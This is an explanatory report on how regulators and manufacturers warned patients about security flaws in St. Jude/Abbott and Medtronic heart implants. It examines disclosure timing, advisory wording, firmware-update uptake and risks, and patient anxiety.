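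### August 2017: an update for 465,000 pacemakers

Abbott wrote to American doctors on August 28, 2017, and the FDA published a notice for patients, caregivers and doctors the next day. The FDA confirmed, in the text reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), that an unauthorized person could get into the pacemakers themselves with equipment anyone could buy, then run down the battery or make the device pace wrongly. The problem affected 465,000 devices in the United States, and the FDA knew of no patients who had been harmed.

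This time the fix was new firmware, the software built into the implant, which would require authorization for any machine trying to communicate with the pacemaker. Abbott could not send the update to patients' homes, so they had to go to a clinic, where someone held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. In rare cases the update could fail, and in very rare cases it could disable the pacemaker completely.

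The FDA therefore recommended that patients and doctors discuss the update's risks and benefits "at their next regularly scheduled visit", rather than telling everyone to have it. They were to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. For patients who relied on constant pacing, it advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing was available. The FDA and Abbott also wrote that they "do NOT recommend prophylactic removal and replacement", meaning surgery as a precaution. Patients who could wait for a routine appointment could infer that nobody thought an attack was imminent.

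Citing the Department of Homeland Security, Abbott told doctors in its letter, *Information About Cybersecurity Firmware Update for Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure* (2017), that an intrusion would take "a highly complex attack" by someone nearby, who could then, for example, stop the pacing. The FDA had stressed that the equipment was easy to get, while Abbott stressed that the attack was hard to carry out, and both were right. CISA gave the fullest account in *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). It explained that an attacker would need to be close and highly skilled, and that someone had publicly demonstrated an attack but no ready-made code for one was available.

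The update was also described in several ways. The FDA called it a recall. Abbott headed its American letter "Important Cybersecurity Advisory", while on its website Abbott (2017) called the update "planned" and said it was being treated as a "field action". The European letter, Abbott's *Information About Cybersecurity Update for Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI/Accent ST* (2017), was an "Urgent Field Safety Notice" about an update that still needed local approval. In *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*, ITPro complained that the reason for the update was unclear, because Abbott called it scheduled and the FDA did not say where its information had come from. The cybersecurity agency did credit MedSec, but patients were less likely to read its advisory.

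### Kramer and Fu's criticism

Daniel Kramer of Harvard Medical School and Kevin Fu, a leader of the 2008 laboratory attack who was by then at the University of Michigan, soon criticized the notice in a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that the FDA had been unclear about whether this was a recall and how far the threat extended, according to Black (2017), in *Pacemaker Incident Provides Important Lessons for Future Device Security Updates*.

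They were especially concerned about patients with pacemakers from other companies. In a passage that Foley Hoag quotes, they wrote that the FDA could have anticipated that news of a "pacemaker recall" would worry these patients. The agency might have said whether the problem affected the whole industry, explained what security it now required of new devices, and reassured the millions of patients the notice did not apply to.

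Kramer and Fu also suggested starting the firmware update at a small group of clinics, Mezher (2017) reports in *Experts Look For Lessons in FDA's Pacemaker Cybersecurity Recall*. Abbott had based its estimate of the failure risk on earlier updates, and the true rate might not be known until tens of thousands of pacemakers had the new firmware. Staff at the first clinics might also have caught practical problems, such as an on-screen alert that let a doctor begin the update with one click, perhaps without knowing the risks.

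The complaint about the word "recall" is only partly fair to the FDA, which called the update "a recall, specifically a corrective action" and listed the models. The confusion arose when people read the FDA's notice alongside Abbott's letter, which did not use the word. Something similar had happened in January, when Payne headed the reprinted FDA notice "Class 1 Recall", the most serious kind, although its text did not use the word "recall".

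The FDA also probably could not have honestly given much reassurance. Kramer and Fu themselves noted that earlier research suggested other makers' devices might have similar weaknesses, and in 2019 the FDA warned about Medtronic's defibrillators. It would have been more honest to tell these patients that nobody yet knew whether their devices were vulnerable, and that they should keep their devices and appointments in the meantime.

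### April 2018: the defibrillators

Later events strengthened Kramer and Fu's complaint about scope. The FDA had written in August 2017 that its notice "does NOT apply" to defibrillators, which was true of the update. But on April 17, 2018, it published a third notice, this time about St. Jude's defibrillators, and the accompanying advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* (2018), listed two of the pacemaker vulnerabilities under the same identification numbers. Defibrillator patients who had read the August notice could easily have concluded that their devices had no such problem. The FDA had reason to be more careful, since it had criticized Abbott over the defibrillators' built-in unlock code four months before the August notice.

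Healthcare Innovation's *Battery cybersecurity alert firmware updates for certain Abbott (St. Jude Medical) ICD* (2018) reproduces most of the FDA's April notice on the defibrillators. The FDA described much the same danger as it had for the pacemakers, plus the risk of inappropriate shocks, and again knew of no patients who had been harmed. The new firmware also warned patients of the battery fault by making the device vibrate if its battery began to drain too fast.

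The FDA's advice was firmer than for the pacemakers. It recommended that all eligible patients get the update at their next regular visit, or when it suited them and their doctors. The battery alarm may be part of the reason, because a faulty battery could run flat in as little as a day. But the FDA gave the same advice to patients whose models had only the security flaw.

Some patients could not get the firmware update. In a letter to doctors in Switzerland, *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates for Certain ICD & CRT-D* (2018), Abbott said that two older families of defibrillators, Current and Promote, could not accept it. A doctor could permanently disable the radio in these devices, much as Dick Cheney's doctor had arranged in 2007, but the patient would then lose remote monitoring by radio. Abbott advised against this for most patients, citing two retrospective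 studies that linked home monitoring to better survival, and acknowledged the studies' limitations. Swiss patients with newer models could not get the update yet either, because it still needed local approval when Abbott sent the letter.

Abbott wrote a separate question-and-answer guide for patients outside the United States, *Firmware Updates to Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators (ICDs) and Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy Defibrillators* (2018). It advised patients against having the device removed and told them that breaking into it would be extremely difficult and that they should keep using their home monitors. It did not tell them that an attacker might stop the pacing, or that the defibrillator could not treat a dangerous rhythm during the three-minute update. The letter to doctors included both facts, along with advice to keep an external defibrillator at hand. Patients deciding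 whether to have the update would have needed to hear these facts from their doctors.

### Who learned first, and whom patients could believe

The short sale put investors ahead of patients. Muddy Waters knew of the alleged flaws for about three months and shorted the stock before it published. Other investors and St. Jude learned of them when it did. Patients had to rely on the news, and for the next 137 days their doctors had no official confirmation of the flaw to help them answer questions. When St. Jude issued its rebuttal on August 26, trading stopped so that shareholders could take it in, but nobody arranged anything comparable for people with the implants.

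Patients had reason to doubt almost everyone who spoke in those first weeks, though it is hard to know how much trust was lost. Muddy Waters, a short seller, would gain if St. Jude's shares fell, and St. Jude, which Abbott was to buy for $25 billion, had good reason to keep them up. Patients who believed Muddy Waters might unplug a useful monitor, while those who saw its report as a market trick might ignore a real flaw. The FDA's notices did little to repair this. They never mentioned MedSec or Muddy Waters, so a patient who had dismissed the August report would not have learned from them that its central claim was partly right.

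MedSec had some reason to go public. St. Jude had received a private warning in 2014 and rated the risks as acceptable, so another might have had no more effect. Public pressure probably hurried the January patch. Muddy Waters was also closer on timing than St. Jude's denials suggested. It had predicted at least two years of repairs, and the FDA's last notice came after about twenty months. The recall it predicted also came, though for patients it meant a three-minute update.

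None of this explains why investors had to hear about the flaws first. If MedSec feared that St. Jude would ignore its findings, it could have taken them to the FDA or the Department of Homeland Security, which could investigate without St. Jude's agreement. By the time of the defibrillator notice, MedSec had reported the vulnerabilities to Abbott and to the government's cybersecurity center, according to CISA.

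## What were patients told when Medtronic's defibrillators had a flaw and no fix?

The researchers who found a flaw in the radio link of Medtronic's defibrillators reported it privately, and no short seller was involved. On March 21, 2019, Medtronic, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security published notices about it. Patients could read official advice as soon as they heard the news, whereas St. Jude's patients had waited 137 days for official confirmation. But Medtronic's first update came more than ten months after the notices.

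### An unprotected radio link

The flaw was in Conexus, the radio system that connects many Medtronic defibrillators to home monitors and clinic programmers. Conexus didn't check who was sending a command (authentication) or whether that sender was allowed to give it (authorization), and it didn't encrypt the data it sent. While an implant's radio was on, someone nearby could read its data or change its settings.

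As many as 750,000 devices had the flaw, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *750,000 Medtronic defibrillators vulnerable to hacking* (2019). The FDA had approved the first device with Conexus in 2006, and Medtronic was still selling some of the affected models. Encryption is hard to add to an implant because the extra computation drains the battery faster. Medtronic's pacemakers did not use Conexus.

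Medtronic credited the discovery to Peter Morgan of the company Clever Security and six researchers with ties to KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and a hospital in Leuven. Medtronic officials told the Minnesota Star Tribune that two separate teams had reported the flaw to the company, which then told the authorities. None of the three notices gives the date of those reports, so patients could not tell how long Medtronic had known.

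Ben Ransford, who had helped break into a Medtronic defibrillator in the 2008 laboratory experiment, told the newspaper it was surprising that such flaws kept turning up. Medtronic officials answered that the experiment had involved a different communications protocol. That is a weak defense, because the experiment had shown the company what an unprotected radio link could allow, and Medtronic had a decade to check its other links.

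### Three notices on one day

Medtronic (2019) wrote its bulletin for patients and doctors, and the FDA gave patients, caregivers and doctors separate lists of advice. The Homeland Security advisory was mainly for security staff. *Homeland Security issues warning about serious Medtronic flaw that might allow hackers* (Dissent, 2019) reprinted the advisory in full.

| | Medtronic | FDA | Homeland Security |
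|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Keep the home monitor plugged in and under your control; use only one from your clinic or Medtronic; report anything worrying | Much the same, and get medical help right away for symptoms such as dizziness or chest pain | Use the monitor only in private places; connect no unapproved equipment to it |
| Clinicians | Keep using the devices as intended | Keep control of programmers; do not replace an implant because of the flaw; discuss security risks before implanting one | Use programmers only in physically controlled clinical settings |
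| Security staff | No separate advice | Run programmers on well-managed networks | Restrict access; disable accounts and services nobody needs |
| Difficulty of an attack | Needs detailed specialist knowledge and a position within about 6 meters | Needs a position close to the device | Needs a position close to the device, but little skill |

The advice was broadly consistent, so patients did not face the contradictions of the St. Jude case. But only one of the three, the Homeland Security advisory, recommended using the monitor in private places, though it attributed that recommendation to Medtronic. Few patients would have looked for it there, among instructions about user accounts.

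The Heart Rhythm Society (2019), a professional association, told clinicians four days later to keep using the devices and following patients up as usual. The Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) posted the bulletin with a summary in Dutch, *Medtronic Security Bulletin, 21 maart 2019 Conexus™ Telemetry en Monitoring Accessores* (2019), which added that Medtronic planned the first update for later in 2019. In the bulletin itself, Medtronic promised only to inform patients and physicians when updates became available, so Dutch readers had a better idea of how long they would wait.

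### How likely was an attack?

No one gave the probability of an attack. Homeland Security scored the missing access checks 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in the "critical" range, and the missing encryption 6.5. It wrote at the top of its advisory that the flaws took a "low skill level to exploit". But Medtronic said hurting a patient would take detailed knowledge of medical devices, wireless telemetry and electrophysiology, the study of the heart's electrical activity.

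Homeland Security rated how easily someone could get into the link, while Medtronic described what that person would need to know to do harm once inside. The score applies to an attacker who already has the knowledge and tools, as the Minnesota Star Tribune explained. CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, a later version of the advisory, replaced "low skill level" with "low attack complexity", which is less likely to suggest that anyone could carry out an attack.

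The FDA was least clear about when an attack was possible. In its list of safety features, it wrote that only a health care provider at a clinic could activate the link. That is true of clinic visits, but at home the implant's radio also briefly turns on by itself to send scheduled reports and safety alerts. Homeland Security explained this, and Medtronic mentioned limited activation times outside the clinic. A patient who read only the FDA's notice could reasonably have concluded that they were not exposed at home.

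Medtronic's chief medical officer for heart rhythm products, Robert Kowal, told the newspaper that the flaw would be "very hard to exploit to create harm". Ransford, who had no part in the investigation and had just criticized the company, said that if he had one of these devices, he would not take the news to mean an attack was coming. His reassurance is more credible than Kowal's because he had no product to defend.

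### Why the advice was to carry on

Medtronic and the FDA both judged that the benefits of remote monitoring outweighed the practical risk of an attack. The benefits Medtronic listed were earlier detection of abnormal rhythms, fewer hospital visits and better survival. In the St. Jude case, patients had to keep the monitor plugged in partly because the patch would arrive through it. Patients would get the Conexus updates at a clinic visit, so the monitor was useful for the alerts it sent to the doctor.

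Patients also had no easy way to opt out. The FDA told clinicians that the affected devices had no setting for turning off Conexus, the wireless link. The Minnesota Star Tribune implied otherwise when it reported that turning off the link would prevent an attack and that Medtronic was urging people to leave it on. Unplugging the home monitor would have cut off the alerts and probably not reduced the risk much, since the radio that an attacker would use is in the implant.

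That is a strong reason to leave the monitor plugged in, and it would have been worth telling patients. The FDA mentioned the missing setting in its advice to clinicians but not in its advice to patients, whom it told only to carry on. People who ask about security may want more than that. Dissent, the blogger who reprinted the advisory, recalled that when their mother got a pacemaker in 2001 and asked the hospital about hackers, the staff told her not to worry, but Dissent kept worrying until their mother died.

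The FDA's request that doctors discuss security before implanting a defibrillator was more useful, because patients who were still choosing could weigh the flaw against the alternatives if their doctor brought it up. Patients who already had a Conexus device could do little about the flaw.

### Which models got an update

Medtronic added to its bulletin four times over the next two years. The dates below are when it made those revisions, and some clinics may have received the software earlier or later.

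| Revision | Days after the notice | Models with an update |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2020 | 315 | Brava (resynchronization model), Evera, Evera MRI, Mirro MRI, Primo MRI, Viva |
| June 4, 2020 | 441 | Visia AF and Visia AF MRI worldwide; Amplia MRI, Claria MRI and Compia MRI in the United States only |
| April 8, 2021 | 749 | Protecta |
| June 3, 2021 | 805 | Amplia MRI, Claria MRI and Compia MRI in other countries whose regulators had approved it |
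| None | – | Concerto, Concerto II, Consulta, Maximo II, Nayamed ND, Secura, Virtuoso, Virtuoso II |

A maker that wants to avoid reporting an uncontrolled risk to the FDA must fix it within 60 days. Even Medtronic's first update came long after that, though neither the company nor the FDA said publicly how Medtronic had classed this risk. The updates also did less than a patient might expect. Medtronic said that it had reduced the devices' exposure to attack and shortened the time the radio was active, but did not say that the updated implants could check who was sending a command.

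Eight model families never appeared in the lists of updates. Medtronic called the April 2021 update "final" and gave no reason for leaving these models out. CISA's advisory from the same month still said that Medtronic was developing patches for more models. A patient with a Secura defibrillator would have had to compare several lists to discover that the device wasn't on any of them. Worse, the bulletin's question-and-answer section said, without noting exceptions, that a patient's device would automatically receive the new software at the next clinic visit.

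The Brava was missing from all three lists of affected devices in March 2019. Medtronic first named it ten months later, when an update was ready. Until then, anyone with a Brava who checked the original notices would have been wrongly reassured. The FDA's notice, as archived in February 2022, still did not list the Brava and still said that Medtronic was developing updates, although the company had released its last one the year before.

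Patients who got the update might not know it, because the clinic's programmer installed it during a routine check. Medtronic advised patients to ask their doctor.

### The programmer flaw of 2018

Medtronic had been much slower to acknowledge an earlier flaw involving the CareLink 2090 programmer and the network from which it downloaded new software. About 33,000 of these programmers were in use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Security researchers say they can hack Medtronic pacemakers* (2018). Packet Storm's *Hack causes pacemakers to deliver life-threatening shocks* reports that the researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts said they first alerted the company in January 2017.

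The public heard about it thirteen months later, on February 27, 2018, in ICS-CERT's *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities*. ICS-CERT, the Homeland Security team that issued such advisories, relayed Medtronic's view that there were "no new potential safety risks" and that existing safeguards were sufficient. Medtronic had made some security changes on its own servers but planned no update to the programmer. The advisory said that nobody could exploit the flaws remotely and rated their severity at 4.9 and 4.8.

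Medtronic wrote in a statement, carried in a MacSurfer press report, that the risks "are controlled, and residual risk is acceptable". Under the FDA's guidance, this rating requires the least from a manufacturer. The company conceded in March that it had taken too long to assess the findings.

Rios and Butts did not accept the rating. In August, at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, they demonstrated an attack on a device programmer. They said Medtronic had produced one patch and no real fix in the 18 months since their report. "They spent more time trying to twist the story than fixing it," Butts said, according to Security Boulevard (2018). They said most other companies they had dealt with were cooperative.

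Medtronic reversed its position on October 11, 2018. It wrote in *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018) that a further review with the FDA and the two researchers had shown that an attacker might exploit some of the flaws remotely and that a patient could be harmed. It also added a second programmer model to the warning. Brennan (2018) reported in *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* that the FDA had confirmed that an intruder could change how the programmer worked, or change the implant itself during surgery or a follow-up visit.

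Medtronic responded by disconnecting the programmers from the download network, a step that the FDA approved and that DAIC (2018) describes as a voluntary recall correction. Company representatives then visited clinics to install updates from a secured USB drive. Medtronic turned the network back on in January 2020, after addressing the vulnerabilities.

Switching off the network was a good compensating control because it had almost no effect on patients. A programmer can adjust an implant without an internet connection, so the burden fell on Medtronic's staff. Conexus had no equivalent control, because switching off its radio would also have stopped the monitoring.

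Medtronic attributes its change of course to the joint review, and the public demonstration in August may well have added pressure. Clinics had to rely for almost eight months on the company's own rating, which was too mild. Five months after changing course, Medtronic was much more open about Conexus.

### Notices since 2021

Most later notices have concerned equipment used with the implant. The American Hospital Association (2023) passed on a warning about Paceart Optima, the system in which clinics collect data from patients' heart devices. An intruder could have run their own software on it or made it unresponsive. Medtronic already had a new version that clinics could install. In December 2025 Medtronic published a bulletin about the CareLink Network, which carries data from home monitors to clinics.

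The company had also published a notice in July 2025 about flaws in the monitor itself. Medtronic (2025) said that an attacker would have to physically tamper with the monitor and that this could not directly harm the patient. Unlike in the Conexus case, Medtronic had begun sending out automatic updates before it disclosed the flaws publicly, starting in June. Patients only had to keep the monitor plugged in.

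Medtronic released the last of those updates on May 7, 2026. One of the vulnerabilities it listed at the time has an identification number from 2018, and CISA (2026) revised its 2018 advisory on the monitor the same day. The final fix for that flaw seems to have taken nearly eight years.

By September 2025 CISA had published 14 advisories about Medtronic products, two each about Abbott's and Boston Scientific's, and one about Biotronik's. These counts cover all kinds of device and are weak evidence of whose implants are safest, since a company will have more advisories if researchers study it closely or if it reports flaws readily. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) describes a weakness much like that of Conexus, found in a Biotronik pacemaker by Marie Moe, who depends on a pacemaker herself, and two colleagues. The model they studied did not authenticate changes to its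 settings or built-in software, and they demonstrated attacks from close by. Laskov does not mention any notice to patients.

Criminals, meanwhile, have attacked the companies' own computers. Seven medical technology companies disclosed cyberattacks in the first half of 2026, and none involved a compromised device, according to Digital Health Insights' *Medtech breaches keep hitting corporate IT, not devices* (2026). Medtronic, one of the seven, detected an intruder in its corporate network on April 15. In early July, news outlets reported that it was telling patients that their health information and Social Security numbers might have been exposed (SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026)). The company had collected the data for product updates and to comply with regulations, so the records a maker uses to find patients when a device is flawed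 are also a target. Medtronic said that the attack did not affect the safety of its devices.

An attack on Boston Scientific on August 25, 2026, came closer to patient care. The company's *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026) told customers that implants were working normally and that patients already enrolled in remote monitoring still had it. But clinics could not activate home monitors for people with new implants. Boston Scientific restored activation on September 8, according to its letter to clinicians, *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026). The attack did not affect the implants themselves, but it left new patients without remote checks for two weeks.

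### Has anyone been hurt?

As of late 2026, there is no publicly known case of a patient harmed by someone exploiting a flaw in a heart implant. The FDA had no reports of such harm when it issued its notices on St. Jude's and Medtronic's devices. In its June 2021 revision of the Conexus bulletin, Medtronic said it had observed no attack, privacy breach or patient harm connected with the flaw. As of May 2026, it had also seen no malicious use of the home monitor flaws.

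How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would notice an attack. Medtronic said it was checking for unusual activity, and its officials told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the defibrillators shut down wireless communication when they receive unusual commands. But a command sent from across the room can reach an implant without passing through the company's network. A clinic might find the altered settings at the next visit, but if the patient had died before then, doctors could easily blame the heart disease that had made the implant necessary. Repeated attacks would probably have been discovered since the 2008 experiment, but a single one might not have been.

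## Did the warnings make patients safer?

No patient is known to have been the victim of an attack on a heart implant, either before the first security notice or since, so it is impossible to show that the notices reduced the number of people harmed. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that there has been little research on whether the FDA's security notices work. Most of the available evidence instead concerns whether patients learned of a flaw and whether they did anything about it.

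Being informed of a flaw is different from being protected against it. St. Jude's January 2017 patch installed itself on home monitors, so it could protect patients who had never heard of the flaw. A patient who read the whole August notice about pacemakers might still turn down the update after discussing it with a doctor. In a few cases the update would stop partway and reload the old software, leaving a patient who had acted on the warning no better protected than before.

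### Who had heard of the flaw?

There is little evidence about what patients knew. Das, Siroky and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity*, describe a 2019 survey of European physicians in which 92% said that patients on remote monitoring never or rarely voiced concerns about the safety of their data. Of the physicians surveyed, 61% acknowledged cybersecurity issues and 38% had taken specific steps to deal with them. The patients may have been content, or nobody may have told them about the risks.

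Patients' sense of being well informed isn't a reliable guide to what they understand. DAIC reports that many felt they had learned enough about possible recalls and malfunctions, but a University of Oklahoma survey of 165 patients found that most did not adequately understand how well the devices perform or how likely a recall is. These findings don't show what share of the 465,000 Americans with affected St. Jude pacemakers learned of the 2017 notice.

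### About a quarter had the update

The figures for what patients did are better. *Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (Saxon, 2018) examined who went ahead with the pacemaker update. About a quarter of the study's 10,854 patients with affected devices had the update, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) adds that these patients had it at their next clinic visit and that the researchers saw no pacing failures.

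Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were the most likely to accept the software update. The usual explanation is that they had more years of exposure ahead of them. A patient with an old pacemaker also had a good reason to wait, because a replacement would come with the new software, which Abbott was loading into every pacemaker it made from August 28, 2017.

Cardiovascular Business also describes a Canadian study of 155 patients, of whom only six (3.9%) had the update. That group is too small to give a national rate, but the gap between 4% and 25% suggests that a patient's decision may have depended heavily on the clinic and what its doctors advised.

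In *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates*, Saxon and Varma (2020) examined how many patients had the updates and how they fared afterwards. Abbott had published its own figures on both the previous November. According to its *Clinical Update* (2019), physicians worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators in 24 months. The company estimated that about 25% of its active devices had received the new software by September 2019.

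The two similar percentages cover different groups, so they don't show that uptake stood still. Saxon counted patients with affected pacemakers, while Abbott counted all its active pacemakers and defibrillators. The defibrillator update also fixed the battery fault (American Hospital Association, 2018), so some patients may have accepted it for that reason alone. Because new devices came with the latest software, the share of patients with protected devices may have been higher than the share who had an update.

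Whether a quarter is a poor result depends on what the notice was for. In 2017 the FDA asked pacemaker patients to discuss the update with their doctors, so a patient who did that and declined the update had followed the advice. By 2019 Abbott was writing that it and the FDA "continue to recommend the firmware update for all eligible patients", which was firmer than the original advice on pacemakers. By that standard, most patients had not done what the company and the agency wanted.

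### What the update could break

The FDA's 2017 notice, as BioSpace reprinted it, gave the rates at which St. Jude's earlier updates had gone wrong. On the day the notice came out, Joshua Corman, a security specialist who served on a federal task force on health care cybersecurity, posted a quick calculation on Twitter of what those rates could mean in numbers of people, Dark Reading's *St. Jude Pacemaker Gets Firmware Update 'Intended as a Recall'* (2017) reports. The sum is easy to repeat. Multiplying each rate by 465,000 gives the number of American pacemakers that would fail in that way if every patient had the update:

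| Failure | Rate in earlier updates | Pacemakers affected out of 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old software reloads | 0.161% | About 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |
| The pacemaker loses its diagnostic data | None reported | No estimate |

The most common failure is the least serious, because it leaves the patient with the same software as before. Lost settings are a minor problem if the clinic has a copy, and the FDA told doctors to print or save them beforehand. The 14 pacemakers that stopped working are the most serious cases. Such a failure is an emergency for a patient whose heart depends on constant pacing, and the device would have to be replaced.

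Saxon's finding of no pacing failures is weak evidence about that last risk, because only about 2,700 patients in the study had the update. At a rate of 0.003%, one would expect fewer than 0.1 failures among them. Even at 0.03%, ten times higher, there would have been a fair chance of seeing none.

Abbott's count was more informative because it covered 406,000 updates. The company reported complications of any kind in 0.032% of them, or roughly 130 patients. About 80 of these patients had discomfort from the backup pacing, nearly 30 had minor problems such as dizziness or breathlessness, and about 16 needed more surgery. The rate of major harm, such as fainting, works out to one patient. Complications were more common with pacemakers (0.050%) than with defibrillators (0.011%).

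These figures can't be compared directly with the FDA's, because the FDA listed device malfunctions and Abbott listed harm to patients. An update that reloaded the old software without harming the patient might not appear in Abbott's count. The figures also come from Abbott, which made both the devices and the update. Still, going by these figures, the update seems to have been about as safe as the FDA had told patients to expect.

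They also include one problem that the 2017 notice did not mention. In some older defibrillators, an existing fault in the communications hardware could prevent the update from finishing and leave the device stuck in backup mode. Abbott put the rate at 0.0037%, about 1 in 27,000, and said some patients had their devices removed. It planned new programmer software to avoid the problem. Kramer and Fu had suggested starting the pacemaker update at a small group of clinics. This would have helped catch common mistakes, but a trial on a few hundred patients would almost certainly have missed a fault this rare.

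### Why a doctor might advise against it

In 2017, a doctor advising a patient had a failure rate for the patch but no figure for the risk of an attack. Tully, Coravos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* that when a patch's failure rate is well documented and the risk of an attack is unknown, some clinicians may advise patients to go without the patch.

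Some of the warnings made patients safer. But Rhea Pimentel, a heart-rhythm specialist quoted in The University of Kansas Health System's *Heart Hacking*, said that "we do not encourage our patients to add the security patch", because the risk of creating a new pacing problem was far greater than that of a security breach.

A rough calculation shows when that advice makes sense. The chance that the update would disable the pacemaker was 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Suppose an attack that the update would have stopped is as bad for the patient as a pacemaker that fails during the update. The update is then worth having only if the patient's chance of such an attack, over the remaining life of the device, is greater than 1 in 33,000, which comes to more than 14 attacks across all 465,000 patients. Nobody knew of even one, so a doctor who expected fewer than 14 had a reasonable case for leaving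 the pacemaker alone.

The case is weaker than it looks, though, because a pacemaker failure during an update is less dangerous than one caused by an attack. Updates are done in a clinic, and the FDA had advised doctors to consider having temporary pacing at hand for people who depended on the device. Someone attacked at home or in the street would have no such help. The update would therefore need to prevent fewer attacks to be justified, perhaps far fewer.

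The danger from the update is largely over in about three minutes, but the danger from the flaw lasts as long as the device does and, as Tully and colleagues note, may change over the years. In 2017 there was no ready-made code for attacking these pacemakers. If someone published some, a patient who had sensibly declined the update might have good reason to ask for it, and would need to be told about the new code.

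Declining the update seems right for an 85-year-old who depends on a pacemaker that is due for replacement next year. A 40-year-old with a new device, whose heart can manage without it for a few minutes, has more to gain from the update. The FDA's advice to decide case by case was reasonable, provided the doctor understood the flaw well enough to explain it.

A patient at the University of Kansas Health System could have received defensible advice about the update along with an incomplete account of the danger. The clinic told patients that remote monitoring is a one-way connection and that only a doctor's office can change an implant's settings. Monitoring is meant to work that way, but the FDA had confirmed in January 2017 that an intruder could alter St. Jude's home monitor and use it to send commands to the implant.

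### Did the notices frighten people?

The studies of anxiety concern recalls for faulty hardware, such as wires that could break, and their results are mixed. They are an imperfect guide to security notices because a cracked wire can fail without warning, while a security flaw does nothing until somebody exploits it. Some people may also find a hidden attacker more frightening than a mechanical fault.

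A study of anxiety after a recall notice needs a comparison group, because many people with defibrillators are anxious anyway. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports rates of 22.6% for anxiety and 15.4% for depression among defibrillator patients in general, with higher rates in those who have had shocks. A survey that found one patient in five anxious after a notice would therefore not show by itself that the notice caused the anxiety. Manish Undavia of Mount Sinai School of Medicine compared 61 patients whose defibrillators were under recall with 43 whose devices were not, according to Healio (2006). In the recall group, 28% already had a history of depression or anxiety, compared with 23% in the other group.

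The studies also tend to be small and to start late. *Psychological Impact of Surveillance in Patients with a Defibrillator Lead under Advisory* covered 160 patients, recruited within a year and a half of a notice about Medtronic's Fidelis defibrillator wires. Only 24 of them were using home monitoring to watch for trouble, and 46 were not affected by a notice. A study like this could detect lasting distress if it was common, but it would probably miss a week of distress right after the news broke, which may be the most likely effect of a security notice.

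Wording seems to matter. When the Oklahoma researchers tested replacing "device recall" with "safety advisory", they found that the language used for a performance problem could directly affect how concerned patients were. This supports Kramer and Fu's complaint about the confusion over the word "recall" in 2017. Different versions of a warning can also be tested before it is sent. Stutts, Conti and colleagues (2007), in *Patient Evaluation of ICD Recall Communication Strategies*, gave each of 66 defibrillator patients one of six written scenarios to see how the way a recall is communicated affects their response. Only about 11 patients read each scenario, and an imagined recall is less upsetting than a real one, but a regulator could run a larger version of the test fairly cheaply.

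Alarm can also harm patients physically if it leads to unnecessary surgery. Healio describes a study by Gould in which some patients suffered complications after their recalled defibrillators were replaced. The FDA and Abbott considered this danger when they advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution.

### Unplugged monitors and busy clinics

Giving up remote monitoring would be more serious than worrying, because patients would lose a real protection. The University of Kansas Health System warned patients that without it a problem with the implant might go undiscovered for months. Pimentel, whose practice there had about 2,000 patients with implants, described "a handful" who asked for old-fashioned checks in the office for safety reasons. If that is typical, few people abandoned monitoring. But it is one doctor's impression of one practice, with no count from before the notices.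 There seems to be no published figure for how many St. Jude patients unplugged their monitors in August 2016, when MedSec's medical adviser recommended it.

People who worry about the security of monitoring may still want it. In a German survey, *The patient perspective on remote monitoring of implantable cardiac devices*, 62.0% of patients had some concern about sending their implant's data through a smartphone, and 40.8% were concerned about data safety in particular. Yet 48.3% said they would welcome the smartphone connection. Almost all the patients said they had coped as well or better since starting remote monitoring. The survey didn't measure whether a security warning would have changed their minds.

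The amount of clinic time the warnings took up is also mostly guesswork, although the update's length gives a minimum. At three minutes each, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have taken about 23,000 hours. If only a quarter of patients accepted, as in Saxon's study, it would have taken nearly 6,000. These figures leave out talking to patients beforehand, printing their settings and checking the devices afterwards, which probably took longer than the update itself. They also leave out long discussions with patients who then declined, and phone calls from people with other models who had heard only that pacemakers were affected.

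### Better-protected devices, and no way to count attacks

The pacemaker update added an authorization check, which better protected patients who received it against the flaw described in the notice. Many Medtronic patients had no such option. Eight defibrillator families never appeared in the company's lists of updates, so patients with those devices could follow all the advice and still have the same weakness in their implants.

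It is much harder to tell whether the updates prevented any injuries. Woods and colleagues observed in 2019 that most connected medical devices lacked activity logs, so devices could have harmed patients without the manufacturers' knowledge. Counting reports of harm before and after a notice wouldn't answer the question either. Ren and colleagues list under-reporting and media-driven over-reporting among the things that weaken safety notices, and a well-publicized warning could easily produce more reports even if the danger hadn't changed.

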